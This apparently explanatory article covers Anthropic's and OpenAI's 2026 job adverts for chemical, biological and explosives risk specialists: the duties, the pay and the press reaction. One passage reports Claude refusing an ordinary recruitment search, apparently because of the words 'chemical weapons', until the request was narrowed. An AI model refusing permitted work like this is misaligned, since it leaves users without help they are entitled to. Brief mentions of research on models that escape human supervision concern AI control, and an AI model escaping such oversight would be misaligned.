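# Why Anthropic and OpenAI advertised for chemical, explosives and biological weapons experts in March 2026

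## What happened in March 2026?

In March 2026 two American artificial intelligence (AI) companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were recruiting specialists in weapons that can kill many people. Anthropic wanted a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and OpenAI wanted a researcher on biological and chemical risks. Each company wanted someone who could help stop its AI models from assisting users who were trying to make such weapons. Anthropic's advertisement still unsettled some people who saw it on social media, and after the BBC reported on both vacancies, outlets from the United States to New Zealand covered the story.

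### The two companies

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Dario Amodei is its chief executive and Claude is its main product. OpenAI, a rival also based in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT, which introduced much of the public to AI chatbots in late 2022. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Anthropic still lists GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, among its staff's earlier projects in its job advertisements.

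Claude and ChatGPT both run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to write text. Users type requests in ordinary language and can ask follow-up questions. People use the two chatbots to write computer code, summarise documents, translate, study for exams and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Laboratories also use them. A model that can explain chemistry to a student has learned a good deal of chemistry, some of which is relevant to weapons.

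### From January to March

Anthropic advertised its vacancy before the March news coverage. A job-site copy of Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) gives a posting date of 13 January. Eight days later, the newsletter Upstarts Media published *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026), which said a reader had sent in the listing as a curiosity. Konrad looked for similar posts elsewhere and found one at OpenAI for a "Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk", a different title from the one that made news in March. Konrad's article covered both companies and correctly explained the purpose of Anthropic's job about eight weeks before the BBC reported the story.

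By March Anthropic was in the news over weapons for an unrelated reason. It had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. On 4 March it received a letter from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) confirming that the department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" to national security. The next day, Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic saw no choice but to challenge the designation in court. OpenAI had meanwhile accepted a deal with the department. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on reporting by the news site Semafor, said the US military used systems containing Claude in the US-Israeli attack on Iran.

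Anthropic posted the policy manager's job on LinkedIn in the middle of this, around 11 March. That date is based on Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026), an Australian article of 18 March, which put the posting "roughly a week ago". Cyber Daily also wrote that the two companies "have begun" advertising, so it had evidently missed the January listing. Anthropic was also advertising a related job at the time, for someone to detect and disrupt misuse of its models. A copy of that listing, *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* (2026), is dated 7 March.

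The advertisement spread from LinkedIn to X, where many people first saw it, according to Mashable's *Anthropic is looking for a weapons and explosives expert. Here’s why* (2026). Some thought it was a joke.

The BBC published its report no later than the morning of 17 March, when Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) cited it at 8:21 US Eastern time. Semafor also mentioned a similar job at OpenAI. On the same day, Capacity's *Anthropic scrambles to avoid ‘catastrophic AI misuse’ with weapons expert hire* (2026) added that OpenAI had posted its vacancy on its own website. By 18 March the story had reached New Zealand, where B2B News' *Anthropic hires weapons expert to block AI misuse* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the BBC the position resembled others it had already created in high-risk fields. Mashable published a fuller statement from an Anthropic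 spokesperson on 20 March.

One date does not fit this order. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *Anthropic and OpenAI Hire Weapons Experts to Prevent AI Misuse* (2026) is dated 13 March, four days before Semafor cited the BBC. The entry's summary, which was written by software, mentions both companies, radiological and autonomous weapons, and legal action. These details match the coverage that appeared from 17 March on, and the January story came too early to include the court case. An outlet may have had the whole story by 13 March, or the monitor's date may refer to something other than publication. Because the entry alone doesn't show which, it is weak evidence that anyone published the March version before the BBC.

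The OECD monitor's entry classes the recruitment as a "hazard", its term for circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. The hazard here is the possible misuse of the companies' models. The entry treats hiring people to prevent that misuse as a sign that the companies consider the threat real.

### CBRN, high-yield explosives and dirty bombs

Governments and arms-control specialists use the abbreviation CBRN for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which can cause mass casualties. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or the toxins that living things produce. Radiological weapons expose people to radioactive material. Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or joining atomic nuclei, which makes them far more destructive and far harder to build.

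Specialists often add a fifth category, high-yield explosives, which are powerful enough to cause mass casualties, making CBRNE (Anthropic writes CBRN-E). ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Weapons of Mass Destruction Development*, a third-party copy of one clause of Anthropic's usage policy, covers all five together. The policy, which sets the rules on what customers may do with Anthropic's models, also forbids them to use its products to develop, produce or test weapons and explosives generally, including less destructive ones.

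A radiological dispersal device, or "dirty bomb", belongs to two of these categories because it uses ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material. There is no nuclear explosion, and the blast may do no more damage than any other bomb of its size, but the contamination can make an area unsafe and costly to clean. Anthropic asked applicants to know about such devices, which fits an advertisement about chemistry because a dirty bomb is partly an explosives problem.

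### Dual use, and a question about pesticide

Most knowledge relevant to these weapons also has peaceful uses, and far more people want it for those. Specialists call knowledge and tools with both peaceful and harmful uses "dual use". Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025; LLM stands for large language model) applies the term to AI as a whole, on the grounds that malicious actors could misuse the same capabilities that make AI promising for scientists.

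Someone might ask a chatbot how a pesticide affects the nervous system. Textbooks explain that some insecticides interfere with an enzyme that nerves need to switch a signal off, so signals continue when they should stop. The person asking might be a farm worker with a headache after spraying, a nursing student with an exam the next day, or a parent who found a child near an open container. But nerve agents, a class of chemical weapon, disrupt the same process in people, so someone interested in those weapons could start with the same question.

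A model that always answered would serve the farm worker well. It would also keep answering as the questions moved from how a poison acts to how somebody might make or use one, and at some point the replies would become real help with a weapon. The conversation is the only evidence the model has of who is typing, and a person with bad intentions can claim to be a nurse.

Refusing everything fails too. It would leave the parent without an answer when one matters, and it would add almost no security, since anyone can find the same general explanation in a library. Blunt refusals also block people who are asking about something else. In January, while researching the job advertisements, Konrad asked Claude to help find similar vacancies at other AI companies. The request was about recruitment, but it triggered Claude's protections, presumably because of the words "chemical weapons", and Claude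 would not answer until Konrad had narrowed the search.

Someone who knows the subject still has to decide where an explanation stops being education and starts being assistance, and the answer differs from subject to subject. A software engineer can build a system that blocks a category of answers but usually can't tell which of two chemistry questions is the worrying one. The difficulty extends beyond chemistry. In *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), a job advertisement from September, Anthropic called it difficult to define "a crisp boundary" between acceptable and harmful requests, because components used in civilian engineering can also go into a weapons system.

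### Uplift and safeguards

People in this field constantly use a measure called uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other means they already have, such as a search engine or the library in the pesticide example. How alarming an answer sounds is a poor guide to its uplift. Dull practical advice that a beginner could not have found elsewhere may give a lot, while a well-known textbook passage about a terrible weapon may give almost none. Uplift also depends on who is asking, since a trained chemist gains little from an explanation that would get a novice past a real obstacle. Semafor described the underlying fear in similar terms, writing that AI has lowered the threshold for coding, art and translation, and might do the same for building explosives or dirty bombs.

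Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from helping people cause harm. Developers train the model to decline certain requests. They can also add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those in a forbidden category. Staff can monitor use for signs of misuse and ban accounts, and a company can limit who gets access to particular capabilities. A usage policy only states what is prohibited, so the company uses safeguards to try to stop customers who ignore it.

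The policy manager was to join Anthropic's Safeguards team, which a company spokesperson described to Mashable as "responsible for preventing misuse of our models". The researcher was to join OpenAI's Preparedness team. Cyber Daily quoted the company as saying that this team's task is "identifying, tracking, and preparing for catastrophic risks" from OpenAI's most advanced models.

### Why people misread the advertisements

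These are the companies' own accounts of their motives, issued after the advertisements had caused a fuss, but Anthropic's January listing makes its account hard to discount. Two months before the fuss, Anthropic was already advertising for a manager to test what models know about chemical weapons and explosives, review traffic for violations and help engineers build detection systems. It sought people "passionate about preventing misuse". Konrad, who apparently read the listing without a spokesperson's explanation, also concluded that the job was meant to prevent misuse, but wondered whether the danger had become more pressing.

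The title "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives" gave a different impression because it names the weapons but not the prevention, and a person scrolling through X will take in little more than the title. The dispute with the Department of War must have added to the confusion, since readers had seen Anthropic mentioned alongside autonomous weapons and war for two weeks. That dispute was about what a government customer could do with Claude, whereas the job concerned what any user might get from it.

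Some of the accurate coverage was also loosely worded. Semafor stated the purpose correctly in its headline but wrote that the new hire would "help the company train its Claude AI", which a hurried reader could take to mean teaching Claude about explosives. The duties Anthropic listed were mainly testing, rule-writing and enforcement. Anthropic kept recruiting for this kind of work. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 "very scary" openings at the company, covering dangers such as nuclear weapons and human-made explosives, and described them as roles designed to stop people from using AI to build such things.

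## What was the Anthropic job, and was it new?

Anthropic was hiring a policy manager to help decide what Claude should tell people about chemical weapons and explosives, and to check that the model and its users kept within those limits. The vacancy was two months old when the BBC reported on it, and Anthropic had been hiring for broader versions of the role since at least July 2024.

### The ten duties

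Anthropic's advertisement listed ten duties, three of them mostly about testing. The manager would design capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, for chemical weapons, the making of explosives, and energetic materials in general (substances that can release a lot of energy very fast, including rocket propellants as well as explosives). The manager would also develop ways to find the limits of a model's dual-use chemical knowledge. A model might explain the theory of a process correctly but get the practical details wrong, and a company needs to know whether its model can also get those details right to judge how much protection it needs. The third duty was to work with other teams on safety benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing one model with the next, and on the guardrails that go with them.

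Anthropic wanted the manager to write threat models, because a danger has to be described before anyone can test for it or block it. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, the broad steps they would take, and where an AI model could help them. For this job, the threat models would cover the path from obtaining materials to producing a usable weapon. The manager would then turn specialist knowledge into "actionable safety requirements", meaning instructions precise enough for an engineer to build from, and would watch for new threats that might require a policy change.

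The manager would help software engineers build and refine systems that spot dangerous requests and tools that automatically act against them. A more general duty was to find and reduce potential misuse in Claude's outputs, so the job covered the model's answers as well as users' requests.

The manager would also review traffic, the requests and answers passing through Anthropic's systems, for possible violations of company policy. This can mean that an employee reads what a customer typed. The last duty was to respond quickly to "escalations", cases that a colleague or an automated system refers to someone more senior because they look serious.

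None of the ten duties mentions laboratory work. The job would mostly involve writing, testing and judging text, but it would require extensive knowledge of weapons.

### Who Anthropic wanted

Anthropic's ideal candidate had a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field, with a focus on explosives, other energetic materials or chemical weapons. The company also looked for "5–8+ years" of experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence, such as detecting these weapons and protecting people from them. It wanted candidates who understood the role of high-yield explosives in dirty bombs and had turned technical knowledge into safety rules.

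The preferred backgrounds were mostly in government and arms control. Anthropic named the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects countries for compliance with the treaty banning those weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It also named national laboratories (the US government's large research centres) and defence contractors. Familiarity with the chemical weapons treaty, chemical databases and computational chemistry would help, as would the ability to explain these subjects to non-specialists.

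Neither list mentioned machine learning experience or programming. Anthropic evidently expected the manager to provide the chemistry expertise and the engineers to handle the software.

The salary was $245,000 to $285,000 a year, less than OpenAI offered for its own vacancy. In the January version, Anthropic added that full-time staff also receive equity in the company.

Anthropic listed a doctorate under "You May Be a Good Fit If You", but set the minimum education at a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience. It also encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every qualification, so a former weapons inspector or bomb-disposal officer without a doctorate could have applied. Similar lines appear in Anthropic's advertisements for other jobs, so they probably reflect general company policy and not a view about how much schooling this job needs.

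### The versions from January to April

The earliest copy is dated 13 January, and a separate job board had Anthropic's text by 16 January. This first listing was for a job in San Francisco or Washington, described as remote-friendly with some travel. It was still online on 7 March, when another job site showed Anthropic's vacancy as a month old.

A second listing appeared at about that time, with New York in place of Washington and no mention of remote work. A job site that captured it on 10 March labelled it four days old, which dates it to about 6 March. Both listings were online on 9 March. The LinkedIn advertisement that Cyber Daily dated to roughly 11 March may well have been the New York version, but the only evidence for that is the timing. It is also unclear why Anthropic posted two listings. It may have wanted two people, or one person in any of three cities.

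The versions differ very little. All the full copies from January, March and April have the same title, ten duties, and lists of required and preferred experience. The most visible change is the position of a short paragraph about the job's purpose, which mentions "preventing catastrophic misuse". In January it was near the end, just above the pay. In the New York listing, Anthropic moved it to the top, under the heading "About this Role".

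That move made the advertisement harder to misread, but it can't have been a response to the press coverage, which came more than a week later. In the Washington listing, the paragraph was still at the bottom on 9 March but was at the top in the copy dated 28 April. Anthropic could have made this second change because of the coverage, or to bring the two listings into line.

The wording on education also changed. In January Anthropic required "at least a Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience". By April the advertisement had separate lines for minimum education, field of study and years of experience, with the years required depending on the level of the job. Anthropic used the same lines in its July advertisements for other posts, so the change was not specific to chemical weapons.

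Six weeks after the BBC's report, Anthropic was still advertising the job and had not changed the parts that had drawn attention. The title was still "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives", and every duty was worded as it had been in January.

### The jobs that came before it

By July 2024 Anthropic was advertising for a policy manager to cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks. A fuller copy of the advertisement, *Product Policy Manager, Bio, Chem, and Nuclear Risks*, was online by September and listed pay of $200,000 to $240,000. The manager would draft rules for all three fields, revise them as difficult cases came in, and work with the Frontier Red Team, an Anthropic group that tests models by acting as an attacker would.

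The 2024 job was for a generalist. Anthropic asked for expertise in "biosecurity, chemical threats and/or nuclear security risks", so applicants needed to know only one of these fields, and the duties included developing deep expertise in all of them. The advert did not mention a doctorate, a minimum number of years of experience, or explosives. Eighteen months later, the company wanted a separate person for chemical weapons and explosives who already had that expertise.

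Anthropic advertised other specialist jobs in between. By February 2025 it was seeking a *Safeguards Senior Analyst, Bio Harms* to enforce its usage policy on biological risks. In July 2025 it advertised for a *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, a nuclear specialist who could also build machine-learning systems, at $315,000 to $340,000. Anthropic said in that advertisement that it already had a team covering all five CBRNE categories, which wrote threat models, built classifiers and measured uplift with government laboratories. By September 2025 it was also recruiting a *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards (CBRN)* to work mainly on biological and chemical misuse.

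These advertisements support Anthropic's statement to the BBC that the position resembled others it had already created. The company had been recruiting for this work for at least twenty months, so the March vacancy did not arise because it had only just noticed the problem. A policy job devoted to chemical weapons and explosives does seem to have been new in January 2026, when Anthropic was dividing the field among narrower specialists.

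### The hiring that followed

The 32 openings that Axios counted in July covered financial scams and cybercrime as well as weapons. Axios gave no breakdown, so the total is a poor measure of how many weapons specialists Anthropic wanted. The company's own job-board records show the same mixture. Its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) went online within an hour of each other on 10 July, five days before the Axios article.

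Several of the openings did concern weapons. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) covered the same subjects as the policy manager's job, and Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) was for someone with a background in physics or nuclear engineering. A similar analyst would handle biological harms. All three posts paid $245,000 to $285,000, the same as the policy manager's job.

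An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company hires experts in sensitive fields to probe its systems for weaknesses and strengthen its protections before it releases a model. That explanation fits the policy manager, who would design tests, better than the analysts in Axios' article, whose advertised work is mostly with models that customers already use.

The spokesperson also explained the blunt job titles, saying they had to name the exact harm to recruit the right candidates. This is believable, since someone who has spent ten years in chemical weapons defence will search for those words and might scroll past an advertisement for a "safety specialist". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment*, a follow-up to the Axios story, accepted the explanation and called the titles deliberate.

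The need to attract specialists explains why the policy manager's title included the words "chemical weapons", but not why it left out "safeguards". A title can name both the harm and the purpose. "Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms" is as specific as the title that unsettled people in March, and nobody is likely to read it as a job making explosives. Anthropic was already using this pattern for its biological analyst in early 2025, so it did not learn it from the reaction in March 2026.

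On 21 July Anthropic advertised a more senior job. *Threat Intel Manager, CBRN-E & Advanced Weapons* (2026) offered $375,000 to $455,000 to someone who would recruit and lead a team of investigators, handle the hardest cases and brief government agencies. Anthropic called CBRNE the "highest-severity misuse category we handle", but described the investigative side of this work as "an emerging function". It wanted detection to move beyond broad screens for harm to signals specific to these weapons. Recruiters often tell candidates that there is something left to build, so the listing may somewhat understate how developed the work was. Even so, it suggests that Anthropic considered its investigations of weapons misuse unfinished in mid-2026.

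On 21 August Anthropic first advertised a job covering conventional weapons, those outside the CBRN categories, and the advertisement reappeared in September. The new manager would be responsible for the company's policy on every class of weapon from firearms to autonomous systems. Much of the danger comes from software, such as a model writing guidance code or operating a weapon itself. The manager would work on threat models, evaluations, guardrails and urgent cases. These duties closely resemble those of the March job, and the pay is the same, at $245,000 to $285,000.

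However, Anthropic would accept people from companies that design or build conventional weapons, whereas for chemical weapons it had asked for a background in defence against them. Arms manufacturers make missiles and drones legally, but an international treaty bans chemical weapons, so legitimate experts have mostly learned by detecting or destroying them, or by protecting people from them.

### Policy managers, enforcement analysts and threat investigators

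Most of these vacancies are for one of three jobs. A policy manager decides which requests count as harmful and tests whether a model follows that policy. An enforcement analyst applies the policy to actual conversations. A threat investigator looks for the people behind serious attempts at misuse.

Suppose an automated system flags a conversation in which a customer asks increasingly detailed questions about a toxic industrial chemical. According to Anthropic's advert, the enforcement analyst would read the exchange and decide whether it is "benign research or a credible attempt at harm". The analyst would also document the evidence, act on any violation and share on-call duty for urgent cases.

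The company's rules might cover weapons agents clearly but be vague about an industrial chemical with many ordinary uses. The analyst would report the gap, and the policy manager would work out what the rule should be, then revise the tests and help engineers adjust the detection system.

If the account seemed to belong to someone with a plan, the case would suit an investigator. In its March advertisement for that job, Anthropic described tracing patterns of behaviour through large datasets and comparing them with open sources and public information about real weapons programmes. Investigators would write intelligence reports and deal with government agencies, and might have to respond at weekends and on holidays.

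The qualifications reflect this division of labour. The chemical and explosives analyst needed experience of content moderation or similar work on a large platform, and expertise in weapons defence was a bonus. The investigator needed that expertise and also SQL and Python, languages that analysts use to search and process data. In February Anthropic was offering investigators $230,000 to $290,000.

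| Job | Main work | Background sought | Advertised pay, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy manager, chemical weapons and explosives | Writes threat models, tests models, helps set the rules | Doctorate; 5 to 8 or more years in weapons defence | $245,000–$285,000 |
| Enforcement analyst, chemicals and explosives | Reads conversations and acts on violations | Chemistry degree or relevant experience; content moderation | $245,000–$285,000 |
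| Threat investigator, CBRNE | Traces the people behind serious attempts | Expertise in chemical defence, biosecurity or a related field; SQL and Python | $230,000–$290,000 |
| Threat intelligence manager, CBRNE and advanced weapons | Builds and leads the team of investigators | Deep expertise; experience leading investigations or analysis | $375,000–$455,000 |

The policy manager's job overlaps with an analyst's, because its ten duties include reviewing traffic and responding to urgent cases. Anthropic may have had nobody else to enforce the rules on chemicals and explosives when it wrote that advertisement, in which case the analyst it sought in July would have taken over some of this work. The overlap could equally be intentional, since someone who writes rules without seeing real conversations is likely to write bad ones.

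### Did Anthropic fill the post?

It is not publicly known whether Anthropic hired anyone for the job. The vacancy was still advertised after the press coverage. A job site marked the New York listing as live, with a posting date of 1 April, and the Washington version reappeared on 28 April. These dates are approximate, because job boards copy listings from one another and may date a copy from the day they made it.

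The site that carried the January copy later marked Anthropic's listing as archived and closed to applications, but gave no reason. Anthropic may have hired someone, withdrawn the job or replaced the advertisement with a new one. The July vacancy for a chemicals and explosives analyst doesn't show whether Anthropic had filled the earlier job. Anthropic wrote that the analyst would work closely with the policy team, but didn't say whether that team yet included a specialist in chemical weapons.

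## What was the OpenAI job, and why did it pay more?

OpenAI wanted a researcher to build tests of what its models could do in dangerous fields, including chemical and biological weapons. The job required machine-learning skills but no knowledge of weapons. It paid more than Anthropic's job because it was a research role, and both companies offer machine-learning researchers more than policy managers.

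### Tests and launch decisions

The main task of OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* role was to "own the scientific validity" of the Preparedness team's capability evaluations. The researcher would design new evaluations based on threat models and maintain existing ones, which meant producing datasets, rubrics, graders and "threshold guidance". A dataset is the collection of questions or tasks the model attempts. A rubric sets out what a good answer contains, and a grader, which can be a person or a program, uses it to score the model's answers. Threshold guidance explains what a score means, for instance when a model needs stronger safeguards.

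OpenAI did not want its evaluations to "stale or silently regress". A test goes stale when every new model scores near the maximum or the questions have leaked into the training data, because a high score then gives very little information. It regresses silently when, for example, a software change breaks the scoring and nobody notices. That could be serious in this field because a broken test can make a capable model look harmless.

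The results would go to OpenAI's leadership. The researcher would write capability reports and contribute to system cards, which describe a new model's risks and test results. OpenAI wanted this material to be "auditable" and reliable enough for leaders to trust "during high-stakes launches", so the researcher would be supplying evidence for decisions about releasing models, which OpenAI makes under its Preparedness Framework. The researcher would also identify emerging risks, build systems to run evaluations at scale, and help develop good practice for them.

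Unlike Anthropic's policy manager, the researcher would not help set the rules or review customers' conversations.

### Why "weapons expert" is a poor description

OpenAI looked for experience in machine-learning engineering, monitoring machine-learning systems, building applications on language models, "and/or another technical domain applicable to AI risk". It wanted a "red-teaming mindset", the habit of thinking like an attacker, and counted first-hand experience of red teaming as a bonus. It set no minimum degree or number of years of experience, and did not ask for a background in chemistry, biology or weapons. Chemistry could arguably have counted as a technical domain applicable to AI risk, but a software engineer who had never studied it could meet every requirement.

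Apart from its title, the advertisement mentions biology and chemistry only through the abbreviation CBRN, in a list of examples that also includes cybersecurity. OpenAI had posted a general vacancy in the same team, *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), on 20 January. The role description, four duties and requirements were the same word for word, so OpenAI had evidently reused its standard text under a specialised title.

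OpenAI may still have looked for some knowledge of biology or chemistry in interviews, and its researcher would not have had to work alone. OpenAI wrote in its advert for a related job, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, that building evaluations might include working with experts inside or outside the company.

Some of the March coverage made the two jobs sound more alike than they were. Cyber Daily reported in a headline that both companies wanted "chemical weapons experts" with five years of experience, but only Anthropic had set that minimum. The passages Cyber Daily quoted from OpenAI's job description match the later copies. The requirements were also identical in the general advertisement from January and the specialised one copied in August, so OpenAI is unlikely to have asked for weapons experience in between.

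OpenAI would consider only "U.S. persons", a legal term for US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. This excluded many engineers, including foreigners living in San Francisco on temporary work visas. OpenAI said the researcher might need access to technology or data that US export rules control. Its advertisements for a policy manager and a red-teaming specialist in the same field did not include this restriction, so it doesn't seem to apply to everyone there who works on weapons risks.

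### How much did OpenAI offer?

In March, The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, put the maximum pay at £335,000, or $455,000, and Cyber Daily gave the same dollar figure. No known copy of the advertisement from March confirms this. The earliest known copy titled *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, an OpenAI listing on a job site in May, gave no salary. A June copy gave a range of $295,000 to $445,000, which Axios also reported in July. By August, a copy on an investor's job board gave $310,000 to $460,000.

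The March figure of $455,000 may be a slip for $445,000. OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for two other research jobs in its Preparedness team. It posted *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) on 19 February and *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026), about models that escape human supervision, on 13 March. However, Cyber Daily quoted the biological and chemical advertisement at length and may have read $455,000 there. A slip is more likely, but OpenAI could have used a different range for a few weeks.

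The August figure may be a pay rise or an older range. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025) offered $310,000 to $460,000 in October 2025, and by June 2026 OpenAI's own site listed the same job at $295,000 to $445,000. But the August copy has a newer description of the Preparedness team than the one Cyber Daily quoted in March. Either OpenAI raised the pay when it revised the text, or the job board combined new text with an old salary. The three reported maximums are within $15,000 of each other, so the uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with Anthropic.

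### Why the researcher earned more

OpenAI's maximum of $455,000 is 1.6 times Anthropic's $285,000, and the ratio is still about 1.6 with either of the other two maximums. Cyber Daily wrote that OpenAI's job paid "almost double", which is true only if you compare OpenAI's highest figure with Anthropic's lowest. Using the June range, the midpoints are $370,000 and $265,000, a ratio of 1.4. At the bottom of the ranges, the ratio is 1.2. These are base salaries, and both companies add equity, so the gap in total pay could be larger or smaller.

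The $295,000 to $445,000 that OpenAI offered seems to have been its usual range for safety researchers, rather than extra pay for knowledge of weapons. The company offered the same range to researchers working on cybersecurity, loss of control and the early stages of model training, none of whom needed to know about chemical weapons. By November it had raised the pay for its cybersecurity researcher to between $380,000 and $500,000, more than any figure reported for the biological and chemical job.

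Anthropic also offered more for machine-learning skills. The salary for its 2025 vacancy for a nuclear specialist with those skills started $30,000 above the policy manager's maximum. Neither company has explained its salaries, but competition for staff is a plausible reason. Every large AI developer wants people who can run experiments on advanced models, while fewer employers are likely to want to hire a former chemical weapons inspector.

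Even $455,000 was less than the salary OpenAI advertised for the head of the same team. That job, posted in December 2025, offered $555,000 plus equity (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned applicants that the job would be stressful.

### The closer match to Anthropic's job

OpenAI had another vacancy that was much more like Anthropic's. A copy of OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2026) is dated 7 March, ten days before Semafor cited the BBC's report. The manager would write policies on how models handle dual-use questions in chemistry and biology, and sort the risks into categories for engineers to use in training data, tests and monitoring systems. OpenAI asked for "strong domain expertise in chemistry, biology, biosecurity, or related fields" and the ability to turn it into rules for a model.

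OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, a version of the job listing on the company's own site, lists pay of $207,000 to $295,000. The midpoint, $251,000, is about 5 per cent below Anthropic's $265,000 for similar work, although OpenAI's maximum was $10,000 higher.

The OpenAI job differed somewhat from Anthropic's. OpenAI's manager would cover biology as well as chemistry, and the advertisement did not mention explosives. OpenAI did not ask for a doctorate or a minimum number of years of experience. In the March version, it accepted experience of making or enforcing policies in national security or scientific research, so a former weapons inspector might have qualified. But in the version on its own site, it wanted "extensive experience" with policies for machine-learning models, which few inspectors have.

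"Weapons expert" best fits OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*. OpenAI wanted at least eight years of technical CBRN experience. The specialist would plan tests that imitate a determined attacker, judge how serious the findings were, and run the company's "bio bounty" programmes, which reward outside researchers for finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards. The specialist would also choose some of those researchers and make the final assessment of biological risk before OpenAI paid an award. The pay range was $158,400 to $320,000, with a midpoint of $239,200. It was unusually wide, perhaps partly because the specialist could work in San Francisco, in Seattle or remotely.

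OpenAI's *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk*, the job that Konrad had found in January, was at the other end of the scale and paid $460,000. The lead would be responsible for all the protections against severe chemical and biological misuse of OpenAI's products, from preventing it to taking action against it. OpenAI wanted experience in deep learning (the technique behind modern language models), software engineering and safeguards for large products, and listed knowledge of biosecurity only as "nice to have".

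| Job | Advertised base pay | Midpoint | Background sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic policy manager, chemical weapons and explosives | $245,000–$285,000 | $265,000 | Chemical weapons or explosives defence |
| OpenAI model policy manager, chemical and biological risk | $207,000–$295,000 | $251,000 | Chemistry, biology, biosecurity or a related field |
| OpenAI biosafety red-teaming specialist | $158,400–$320,000 | $239,200 | At least 8 years of technical CBRN experience |
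| OpenAI researcher, biological and chemical risks (June) | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 | Machine-learning engineering or another relevant technical field |
| OpenAI research lead, chemical and biological risk | $460,000 | $460,000 | Deep learning and software engineering |

All three jobs that called for specialist knowledge of chemistry, biology or weapons have salary ranges with midpoints between $239,000 and $265,000, whichever company offered them. The two that called mainly for technical AI skills pay at least $100,000 more.

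OpenAI also split up work that Anthropic combined in one job. It gave the tests to its researcher and the rules to its model policy manager. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* offered $325,000 for a separate person to handle threat models for every kind of misuse, including biological and cyber attacks, and for the risk that a model acts against its developers' wishes. OpenAI has also sought a product manager with a background in biology to work on biological safety.

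OpenAI was recruiting colleagues who would know chemistry, so it is less surprising that the researcher didn't need to. Because of this division, the two jobs that the press paired in March are also a poor basis for comparing how much the companies value weapons expertise.

### OpenAI's earlier advertisements

Like Anthropic's job, the researcher's job was not new. A job site posted OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Preparedness (Biology/CBRN)* (2025) on 27 February 2025, more than a year before the BBC's report. The duties, requirements and restriction to "U.S. persons" were nearly the same as in 2026. In both years, OpenAI put biology in the title but did not ask for knowledge of biology.

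In early 2025 OpenAI asked only for someone to build and refine evaluations. The main addition by January 2026 was a paragraph making the researcher responsible for the evaluations' scientific validity and for producing evidence for launches. The 2025 job paid $245,000 to $440,000. By June 2026 the bottom of the range had risen by $50,000 and the top by $5,000.

OpenAI advertised for the research lead next. One copy of *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* is dated 23 September 2025, and a month later the job appeared as OpenAI's *Lead Research Engineer / Scientist, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2025). The lead would build the protections, while the 2025 research engineer would measure what models could do. A job board still marked the vacancy as live at the end of March 2026. Job boards can be slow to remove old listings, but if this one was accurate, OpenAI had at least three openings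 for work on chemical and biological risks when the story broke, though most of the coverage mentioned only one.

The researcher's vacancy had closed by August, and OpenAI has since removed the page from its careers site. The company has not said publicly whether it filled the job.

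## How did the press and the public react?

Most of the March coverage was based on the BBC's report, which other outlets shortened, translated and mixed with news of the war in Iran. Nearly all correctly reported that the companies wanted to prevent misuse. They were less reliable on the details, and some linked the recruitment to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although Anthropic had advertised its job about six weeks before that dispute came to a head.

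### How the story spread

GMX's *Anthropic looking to hire a weapons expert to prevent tech misuse* summarised the BBC's report. It described the two vacancies and quoted one outside commentator, Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents the BBC programme *AI Decoded*. Hare asked whether it was ever safe to use AI systems to handle information about such weapons, and objected that the work was "happening out of sight".

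Much of this soon appeared in The Jerusalem Post, New Zealand's B2B News and South Korea's Financial News (*Anthropic hires weapons experts to "block AI-powered lethal weapons"*, 2026). In India, *Anthropic, OpenAI hiring chemical, weapons experts to avoid 'catastrophic misuse' of AI* (Agarwal, 2026) summarized an Indian Express article in three sentences for the news app Inshorts. SuperKalam's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic are hiring chemical, weapons experts* turned a newspaper article into revision notes for India's civil service exam, with a multiple-choice quiz that 876 students had attempted.

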